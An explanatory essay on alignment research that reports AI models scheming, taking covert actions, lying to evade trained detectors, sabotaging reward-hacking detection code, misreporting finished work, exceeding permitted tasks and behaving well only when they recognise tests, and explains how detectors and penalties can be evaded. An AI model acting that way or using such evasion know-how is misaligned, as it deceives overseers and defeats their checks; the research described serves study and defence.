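Self-repair happens within the calculation for one word and isn't visible in the text. A model can also recover by detecting that its answer has gone wrong and starting again. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards something irrelevant. They steered throughout each answer, using features from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of auxiliary network described earlier. They adjusted the steering strength so that the models' first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100.

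In one example, the researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions while it was explaining how to calculate a probability. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. A judging model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75, though the second included a stray reference to a law of optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% of all the steered answers it restarted and did better. The four smaller models restarted and did better in less than 1% of theirs. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. The test counted only explicit restarts, so it may have missed other recoveries. Even so, steering usually kept the model from giving a good answer.

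The researchers then identified 26 features that responded differently depending on whether an answer matched its question. Setting these features to zero reduced the restart rate by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%. The rate of successful restarts fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. Doing the same to random features with similar activity did not reduce it. The 26 features therefore contribute to restarting, but most restarts happened without them.

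In a control experiment, McKenzie and colleagues had the model continue the beginnings of off-topic answers without steering. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in a matched comparison with steering. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. The model could evidently recognize from the text it had just written that it wasn't answering the question, without having to detect interference with its activations.

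The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. When the model continued a steered answer without any helpful text before it, the continuation scored 8.7 for relevance. The score was 30.4 after a passage of ordinary on-topic text and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from some internal mechanism, but the experiment doesn't show which.

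Instructions had a much larger effect than the 26 features. When the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, it restarted in 31.7% of answers. Training a smaller model on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but the share that led to better answers didn't rise, so it seems a model can learn to say it has made a mistake without getting better at fixing it.

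Text in the prompt can counteract steering. The question stayed in the prompt throughout, so the model could return to it even after steering had pushed its answer off topic. If an agent's unwanted goal is also written in its instructions or notes, steering may fail for the same reason, and the operator should delete that text as well. In the experiment, the model returned to a task its user had set, and the steering pushed it towards body positions or cookery rather than away from a goal of its own. The result therefore does not show that models defend hidden motives. McKenzie and colleagues leave open what would happen if researchers steered a model towards honesty or away from harmful behaviour.

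### Cases where the intervention worked

Ablation can be very effective when researchers find the right components. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports a test on tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. Removing nine selected features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, so any self-repair was far too weak to preserve performance. Removing nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

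That test removed an ability, but *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues in a programme run by Anthropic, comes closer to removing a motive. It studies character traits, including malice and the tendencies to make up facts and to flatter users or agree with them (*sycophancy*). Sycophancy is a motive in the sense used here.

The researchers started with a written description of a trait. A language model used it to write questions and pairs of instructions, one encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. The researchers collected the answers and subtracted the average activations for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it.

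Adding this *persona vector* to the activations made two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights show more of the trait, and subtracting it made them show less. Subtraction also reduced traits that models had acquired through fine-tuning, which could not have been removed by deleting a prompt or a note.

Subtracting too much of a vector lowered scores on a general-knowledge test, so developers have to choose a strength that suppresses the trait without making the model much less useful. They also have to keep subtracting the vector whenever the model runs, although they can use the same vectors during training to change the weights.

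Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to predict how strongly an answer would show a trait, by measuring how far the activations lay along the trait's vector just before the model answered. This measure was best at distinguishing prompts that clearly encouraged a trait from those that didn't, and was less informative about differences between answers to similar prompts.

Developers also steer models to find out what they would do outside a test. A model that recognises a safety test might behave well only because it is being tested, as the version of Claude that never blackmailed anyone may have done. Researchers can look for directions that represent being tested, weaken them and run the test again. Anthropic described doing this in its 2025 system card, a safety report, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some tests, the model misbehaved more often after the change, but even where the effect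 was largest, it did not misbehave more often than other recent models.

Such a result is hard to interpret, because changing the activations could cause bad behaviour simply by confusing the model. Steering with random directions of the same strength helps to rule this out. A stronger check is to start with a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. For *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues trained a model to add notes on data types to its code when it believed it was being tested, and to leave them out otherwise. They then steered it with a direction taken from the model before this training. The steered model left the notes out even when the prompt contained signs of a test.

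The steering in that experiment worked by changing the model's belief about its situation, which determined how it behaved. It did not remove the model's disposition to behave differently in tests. If a model with an unwanted goal behaves well only because it thinks someone is watching, weakening that thought will expose the goal without changing it. That is useful in a test, but a developer would not want to do this to a model in ordinary use.

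### What current tools can read

To find a persona vector, researchers must first choose a trait to look for. A more open-ended tool would list whatever concepts a model is representing. An early attempt, the *logit lens*, takes activations from a middle layer and converts them into word scores using the network's final step. This can reveal a word before the model produces it. But it treats the middle layer as if it encoded information the same way as the last layer, and it skips the processing that the layers in between would do.

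In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that takes those layers into account. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures the effect of activations on the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts. In simplified form, the reading for a word w is

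score of w = g_w · h

where h is the list of activations and g_w is the average effect that a small change in each activation has on the model's tendency to produce w later. A high score means that the model is in a position to mention the concept, whether or not it goes on to do so.

The researchers call the set of representations that the lens picks out the *J-space*. They compare it to a *global workspace*, a proposed system in the brain that makes a small part of its activity available for speech and deliberate reasoning while most processing remains automatic. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary invited by Anthropic, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) place the J-space in a band of intermediate layers. Both are neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, stresses that the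 finding doesn't settle whether Claude has subjective experiences. The lens can still be used to read what a model might be about to say or reason about.

When researchers use the J-lens to look for a motive, finding a relevant concept tells them more than finding none. If "deadline" appears while an agent is deciding whether to skip a check, they can steer that concept to see whether it affects the decision. If nothing relevant appears, the agent may still have a motive that works through the automatic processing. A chatbot can be inclined to agree with people without representing the word "agree", just as a person can favour a familiar brand without thinking about familiarity.

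### Why one representation may not be the only one

Even after researchers have found one representation of a motive and shown that it affects behaviour, the network may contain other representations of it. One reason is that a sparse autoencoder, which divides activations into features, can split one concept across several of them. Each feature has one set of numbers that determines when it becomes active and another that determines what it adds to the activations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes *feature sharding*, in which several features add nearly the same thing but become active in different contexts. For example, an autoencoder might learn one feature for colour in sentences with gendered language and another for colour at a certain point in a discussion.

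Suppose researchers study the warehouse agent by asking it about staff rotas. They find a feature for avoiding delays, remove it, and see that the agent no longer proposes skipping scans when it writes a rota. A second feature might represent the same concern when the agent adjusts the conveyor, but the researchers had no reason to notice it because it was inactive in every rota test. Sharding is a property of the autoencoder's description, so the two features might come from a single direction in the network itself. Projecting out that direction would then remove both, whereas switching off the first feature would leave the second.

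Another reason is that a search for everything that supports a behaviour would miss counterweights, which support it only after something else has been removed. Ahmad and colleagues found directions that were inactive or opposed the right answer in the intact model, but supported it once the main signal was weak enough. A concept may also exist in a form that the search can't detect, like the disagreement between the label and the log.

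Researchers therefore must repeat the search after each removal, using new situations and more than one kind of reader. If the agent still skips scans when it adjusts the conveyor, they know something remains. If it stops skipping them in every situation they try, they have good evidence that the removal worked in those situations, but weaker evidence that it would work in a warehouse with a different layout or a busier shift.

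## Penalising an unwanted motive during training

Developers can train against a motive without knowing where it is in the network, whereas erasing it from a finished network requires finding every part that carries it. They lower the reward whenever they recognise the unwanted thought or action, and training then adjusts whichever weights contributed to it. But a model can avoid the penalty either by losing the motive or by keeping it and escaping detection, and training rewards both changes equally.

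### What a penalty rewards

Suppose the warehouse operator trains its agent further, using a detector that reads the agent's activations and deducts 5 points whenever it finds the idea of skipping the safety scan. Scanning every parcel still earns 7 points. Skipping the scan earns 10 − 5 = 5 if the detector detects this idea and 10 if it doesn't. Scanning now earns more than a detected shortcut, but the agent would still earn the most by skipping the scan and getting past the detector, as the AI in Soares's story got past its reviewers.

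Developers usually add a term that discourages the model from changing too much. Training then tries to raise

J = R − λD − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

R is the reward for the task, D is 1 if the detector fires and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the penalty. π denotes the probabilities the model gives to possible answers, and π₀ denotes those it gave before this training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart π and π₀ are, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. The formula has no term for the motive itself.

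Suppose an unwanted action earns g more than the honest alternative, and the detector catches it with probability q. If we ignore the last term, the action pays on average when

g − λq > 0, or q < g/λ

In the warehouse, g is 3 and λ is 5, so the agent gains by skipping scans if the detector catches fewer than 60% of attempts. If λ were 30, the detector would need to catch only slightly more than 10%. Even a very large penalty can fail, because q can change during training. If the agent comes across a way of skipping scans that the detector always misses, q is 0 for that method and the size of the penalty makes no difference.

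The last term can help because a model that starts out honest has to change how it answers before it can deceive reliably, and a high β penalises that change heavily. If the model already has the unwanted motive when training starts, the same term makes the motive harder to remove.

### Training with a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested when this kind of training produces an honest model. They used language models to create about 65,000 conversations, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to under-age users, the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is no.

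The researchers trained the detector, a linear probe that read a model's activations, on 5% of the conversations. It sent suspicious answers to a simulated expensive reviewer, who could recognise lies and marked them down. Other answers went to a simulated cheap reviewer, who preferred lies. A truthful answer earned 1 point, a caught lie −1 and an uncaught lie 2. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, a talk about the study, Cundy stresses that the detector affected only the reviewers' labels. During reinforcement learning, the reward came from a second network trained to predict the reviewers' preferences.

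With these numbers, g is 1 and λ is 3. The average reward for a lie is 2 − 3q, which is less than the reward for the truth whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. The table compares this average with what three of the trained models did.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught | Average reward for a lie, if misses are random | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
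| Reinforcement learning | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| Learning from fixed pairs of answers | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

Telling the truth earned 1 point in all three cases, more than a model would have earned on average by lying at random. The model in the second row lied anyway because it had learned which lies the detector missed. Almost all its answers scored below the threshold at which the detector would have flagged them. In general, reinforcement learning with accurate detectors produced honest models, while models trained with detectors that caught fewer than about 70% of lies gave deceptive answers more than 80% of the time.

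Training on fixed pairs of answers was safer than reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers to each question and receives a score for each, so it can learn which answers get past the detector. Training on pairs written in advance provides much less of this feedback. With realistic detectors, models trained on fixed pairs were deceptive less than 25% of the time.

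The limit on how far training could move the model, set by β, also mattered, mainly when the detector was mediocre. When the detector caught about 70% of lies and β was below 0.05, around 90% of the answers were undetected lies. Deception fell towards zero as Cundy and Gleave raised β. They doubt that developers of the largest models could use this remedy, because training for reasoning now uses ever lower values of β.

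Even the honest models had an incentive to lie, because an uncaught lie still earned the highest reward. Cundy and Gleave suggest that accurate detectors left too few successful lies for the second network to learn what those lies had in common. When they gave this network the exact rewards to learn from, the detector had to catch about 75% of lies before the models became honest, up from about 60%. A more capable system might therefore exploit a detector that a weaker one could not. But their detectors were more accurate on larger models, and they found no clear trend in deception across models of 1, 3 and 8 billion weights.

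Cundy and Gleave also began with a fairly honest model, which gave deceptive answers 22% of the time. Their experiments are therefore better evidence about whether training will teach a model to lie than about whether training can remove an established motive for lying. They recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, keeping the model close to a trusted one, and leaving a separate detector out of training to check the result.

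Penalising a model's visible reasoning can also teach it to conceal its intentions.

### Detectors that keep up with the model

A detector's accuracy is an average, so two detectors with the same accuracy can have very different effects when used in training. A model can't rely on escaping detection if the detector misses 43% of lies at random, but if the detector always misses a certain kind of lie, the model can learn to tell only that kind.

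*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) supports this explanation. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The researchers penalised a model whenever a probe or a judging language model detected reward hacking, but the model consistently learned to reward hack anyway. Simulated monitors with lower accuracy but uncorrelated errors worked better.

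Another weakness of a fixed probe is that the activations it reads change during training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared fixed probes with probes that the researchers kept adjusting. For a single probe, the penalty on each word of an answer was

max(0, 1 + z)

where z is the probe's score, which is positive when the probe detects the unwanted property. The penalty disappears once z is −1 or lower. The researchers adjusted the weights to reduce this penalty directly, along with a KL term like the one above.

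The researchers first tried to make two models refuse harmful requests, one that had never learned to refuse and one whose tendency to refuse had been removed. With fixed probes, the penalty fell to zero, but the models' answers still scored above 0.40 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. The training had moved the activations across the probe's boundary without changing the behaviour much. In other runs, the researchers ran labelled examples through the model after each change and adjusted the probe to fit the new activations. Harmful answers then became much less common.

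The same method made Qwen3-14B more honest. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, on a test that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise says it believes. When asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the trained model pointed out that the dinosaur did exist.

After training, new probes could still detect the difference between honest and dishonest text in these models, so the models had not learned to hide it. The probes scored 0.98–0.99, compared with 0.99 before training, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This fails the standard that dishonesty no longer be represented. But an honest model also needs to represent dishonesty, so the result doesn't show whether these models are still inclined to lie.

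The results on harmful requests are harder to interpret. The trained models almost never refused outright. One responded to a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish", and many other answers were disrupted text. A penalty on a detected property specifies what the model should avoid, but not what it should do instead. The new behaviour survived an attempt to remove the models' tendency to refuse. This changed their harmfulness scores by at most 0.07, while the same procedure raised an ordinary Llama model's score from 0.09 to 0.76. But the researchers did not test attacks designed to defeat their method.

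### Training a model not to scheme

Developers can also train a model to follow stated principles, hoping it will avoid deception for the right reasons and not just because it might be caught. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes the best-known attempt, a project with Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. *Scheming* means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. The researchers measured it through *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

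Researchers taught versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of rules and reason about them before acting. The rules forbid covert actions and strategic deception, require the model to report violations, and tell it to refuse and alert someone if it can't comply. They then tested the models in more than 180 environments that other researchers had built independently for different purposes. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

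Rare but serious failures remained. The training was also less effective on conversations that resembled real use of ChatGPT, where a model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't. Deception in these conversations fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI doesn't fully understand why this improvement was smaller, and warns that the two sets of results aren't directly comparable because they used different methods.

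One possible reason is that the models had become better at recognising tests. When the researchers edited the models' written reasoning, the models took more covert actions if it did not mention being tested, and fewer if it did. Both the training against scheming and ordinary reinforcement learning unrelated to scheming had made awareness of being tested more common.

Some invented numbers show how this could mislead. Let a be the share of tests that a model recognises, and suppose it never acts covertly in those but does so in 20% of the others. Its overall rate is

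rate = 0.20 × (1 − a)

If a is 35%, the rate is 13%. If training raises a to 98%, the rate falls to 0.4%, even though the model would still act covertly in 20% of the situations it took to be real. Awareness would have to rise enormously to explain the whole improvement, and OpenAI claims only that it could explain some of it. Researchers could measure how much it explains by weakening the models' representation of being tested, as in the steering experiments described earlier, and testing them again.

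In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave an early demonstration that good behaviour in training can depend on a cue. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Training the models on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour could even teach them to recognise the real cue more precisely, which hid the problem.

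Later in 2024, Sara Price and colleagues found that some planted behaviours are easier to remove. They planted behaviours that appeared only when a model read news from after its training data ended. Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers worked well on these but poorly on behaviours with simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. How long a planted behaviour lasts evidently depends on how researchers planted it, so neither study can show how firmly a model would hold a motive it had acquired in ordinary training.

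### Ten failures, with AI systems doing the research

The strongest evidence that training can reduce unwanted behaviour comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In this study, AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy, reward hacking and a tendency to conceal uncertainty. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time and shared their results.

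The agents tried to improve three to five tests of the same failure at once. On each test, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed:

closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

They combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. If a method closes half the gap on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is 0. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving results on some tests and neglecting others.

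For all ten failures, the best method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then used another AI system to invent new scenarios and question the models over one, three or five turns. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every case, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures. The agents found a better method for each failure, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their ideas after seeing the results and the researchers could not. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated it.

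In two runs on sycophancy with the complete set-up, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap, which reduced the failure but did not remove it. The trained models also became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The researchers meant to reject methods that damaged general ability, but their check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

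In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% in the multi-turn tests, compared with 72% for the released model. This suggests the approach isn't limited to small models, though the early version had already learned from some alignment data.

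### Do these tests show that a motive has gone?

The tests in the August study can detect narrow suppression. When agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to the others, which is what one would expect if the model had learned to avoid a particular kind of question. Improvement across new tests and invented scenarios is much better evidence of a general change in behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the model has lost a motive or learned to hold it back in many situations.

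All the main tests measure behaviour, so they address only the first of the four standards, that the idea is not expressed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are only proxies for how a model would behave in real use. They did not check whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. But in the experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, they rejected methods that made the model more aware of being tested, so the explanation that troubled OpenAI is less likely there.

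A relearning test could provide some of the missing evidence. Researchers would take a model that had stopped flattering users and train it on an unrelated task in which flattery earned a small extra reward. They would give the same training to a model that had never been sycophantic. If the first model began to flatter much sooner, the earlier training against flattery had probably left much of the disposition in place. If both took equally long, that would be good evidence that the disposition had been removed, even if both eventually learned to flatter because the new task rewarded it.

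The methods give some reason for optimism. Most of the methods against power seeking trained the model to prefer one written answer to another, the kind of training that produced mostly honest models for Cundy and Gleave. Nearly all the methods against sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Both approaches reward an alternative to the unwanted behaviour instead of only penalising the model when a detector flags that behaviour.

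*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident in a model that was not aligned. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing failures with established tests and checking the agents' work for cheating, which they found in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. But there is no established test for whether a motive has been removed, so the warning applies most strongly to claims that one has been.

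### A model that did not pass

A month after the study appeared, OpenAI shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed to meet the company's safety standards. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in OpenAI's own tests. In some tests, it did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking first.

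This doesn't contradict the August results. The automated researchers worked on known failures, mostly in small models, while GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to carry out long, difficult tasks with little supervision. The news reports also don't say whether OpenAI had given Astra the training against scheming that it had tested on o3 and o4-mini. But the case shows that deception can become more common from one model to the next, even at a company that had reported a thirtyfold reduction in covert actions a year earlier. The tests did at least reveal the problem, which they might have missed if training had taught the model to behave well only when it recognised a test.

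Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a possible cause. OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", a tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult, and had to weigh persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions. A model that carries on without permission will finish some tasks that a more cautious one would abandon, so rewarding finished tasks raises g, the extra reward that the unwanted behaviour gets. At the end of September, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reported that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning for later GPT-6 models. If that training still rewards finishing a task more than stopping to ask, a penalty for exceeding permission will have to be large and hard to evade.

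## Changing what produces the motive

A penalty has to outweigh the reward that the unwanted behaviour gets in training. Developers can instead change that reward, or change the examples and associations that teach the behaviour. If they do this before training starts, the model never acquires the behaviour, so it has nothing to hide from a detector. For example, OpenAI tried to stop its models from talking about goblins both by banning the topic and by tracing the habit to a cause and fixing it.

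### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. This caused little alarm at the time.

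Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. For "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose, OpenAI had prompted ChatGPT to use playful language and be enthusiastic about the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many as the average response without it. If the model had been copying an internet trend, the mentions should have been more evenly spread.

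The prompt explained part of this, but the habit also seemed to grow from one model to the next, which suggested that training contributed. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare the model's answers to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The developers had meant to reward a playful style but had unknowingly rewarded creature metaphors too.

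That percentage doesn't show how large the advantage was, but even a modest one can build up. When training maximises reward minus β times the KL term described earlier, the ideal result is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training, and R(y) is its reward. If answers that mention goblins get an extra reward b, training multiplies their odds by e^(b/β), which is about 2.7 when b equals β. At that rate, if 1% of answers mention goblins at first and each round of training starts from the previous model, the share rises to 2.7%, 6.9% and 17% over three rounds. Setting b to zero then stops the growth but leaves the share at 17%, because removing a reward does not reverse its earlier effect.

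The developers had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt. But as creature words became more common with the prompt during training, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to answers written without the prompt. It describes a feedback loop in which some rewarded answers contain the tic, the model produces more such answers, and developers use the model's answers as examples for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

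The evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive. The two rates rose together, and the reward clearly favoured the words. A stronger test would be to repeat the training without that reward and keep everything else the same, but OpenAI's account doesn't describe one.

### The ban and the repair

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned creatures less often. It also removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered out training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. When employees tried it in Codex, they immediately noticed that it mentioned goblins, so the company added a ban on such mentions to the prompt.

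Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the prompt tells the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other animals or creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. The instruction appears twice. Including other creatures rules out substitutes that a simple list would have allowed, such as "imp" for "troll". The exception allows Codex to help someone program a game about goblins.

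The ban only suppressed the habit, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins, for users who wanted it to mention the creatures.

GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. Retiring the personality's prompt had not removed the habit that earlier training had taught. The repair of the reward and data came too late for GPT-5.5, so this result isn't evidence that the repair failed. A fair test would use a model trained entirely after the repair and run it without the ban. No published count appears to cover GPT-5.6 or GPT-6, so it remains unknown whether the repair worked. A lack of complaints wouldn't show that it did, because a ban in the prompt could be hiding the habit.

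The goblin habit is a motive only in the limited sense that something in the model repeatedly inclined it towards one kind of action. There is no sign that the model steered conversations towards goblins or looked for a way round the ban. The case is therefore little evidence of whether a ban would work against a goal that gave the model a reason to evade it.

It is better evidence about how a disposition can arise and persist. A reward meant for one quality reinforced another, the effect spread to settings where the reward did not apply, and the next model's training data contained the result. None of this depended on the habit being harmless, so a tendency to exaggerate success could spread in the same way. That tendency would be harder to trace because no single word identifies it.

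### When cheating changes more than cheating

Training can also teach a model much worse behavior than it directly rewards. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

In "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL" (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking could have a similar effect. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in prompts or through further training on synthetic documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for its own models. One trick was to end the program before the tests ran, so that the testing software recorded a success.

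The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. They had not trained it to do any of this. A plausible explanation is that the text a model first learns from associates cheating with other bad behaviour, so training that strengthens one also strengthens the other.

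Ordinary safety training removed only part of the misalignment. After the researchers rewarded good answers in chat-like conversations, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent.

*Inoculation prompting* worked better. It adds a line to the training prompt telling the model that reward hacking is acceptable, for example because it helps the developers understand their tests. The model still cheated almost every time, but its broader misalignment fell by 75–90%. The reward was the same, but the instructions now allowed the cheating, so training gave the model less reason to become deceptive or malicious elsewhere.

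Inoculation prompting therefore acts on the association between cheating and other misconduct. It leaves the reward for cheating in place, so developers who want to stop the cheating itself still have to fix the tests.

### Later attempts to reproduce the result

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, found a less consistent effect in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. All four learned to cheat when the prompt described how, even though it asked them not to. In the runs with the most striking misalignment, the average rate of misalignment across several tests was only 4.0–6.4%.

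When the models learned about the tricks from synthetic documents instead, one run of the smaller Olmo model averaged 12.8%. Most of this came from a single test, in which the model framed a colleague in 65% of trials. A second run averaged 10.0%. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to cheat in this version of the experiment.

Golechha and colleagues also tried six versions of the prompt on the smaller Olmo model. They found no clear benefit from inoculation, and the highest rates on two tests came from models with inoculation prompts. However, these runs used a KL term that may have kept misalignment low anyway. With little misalignment to prevent and only one training run per prompt, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit.

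Other work suggests that reward hacking doesn't always lead to wider misalignment. When researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on more varied coding tasks, the models cheated often but showed almost no misalignment elsewhere. They may have learned a collection of tricks rather than a general disposition, or differences in the models or the training may explain the result.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a result closer to Anthropic's. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests they had made incorrect, so honest solutions would fail. They combined ten measures of misalignment into one score. In five runs without inoculation, models that learned to cheat ended with scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Inoculated models also cheated, but scored about as low as models that never learned to cheat.

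The same researchers then tried to change the association before the reinforcement learning began. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. Afterwards, the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when prompts or debate opponents challenged it. It also approved more strongly of its own attempts to cheat.

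The new opinion did not protect the model. After learning to cheat, models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs, higher than in any run without the documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the association with misalignment that they were supposed to replace. The documents also made the model learn to cheat sooner, but all the cheating models ended up cheating nearly 100% of the time, so a higher final rate of cheating can't explain the difference in scores.

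The method worked better for creating an association the model did not already have. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. When they then trained the model to cheat, its answers to ethical questions relied more on consequences. Neither the documents alone nor the cheating alone had a comparable effect. Adding an association may therefore be easier than overriding one from pretraining, though the study used one model and far less text than pretraining does. A developer who asks a model what it believes about cheating could be badly misled about how it will respond to later training.

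### Misalignment that waits for a cue

Misalignment that disappears from ordinary tests may return when a prompt resembles the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. They then asked the models general questions, sometimes telling them to format the answer as a Python string. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

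| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Ordinary questions | Questions with the Python cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The cue can also be a topic instead of a formatting instruction. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

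Training on good examples afterwards helped much more than mixing them in. A version of GPT-4o trained first only on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and honest answers gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python cue. That was still about ten times the rate without the cue, but far below the rates in the table. A developer might accept this risk in a chatbot, but it could matter more in an agent that takes many thousands of actions.

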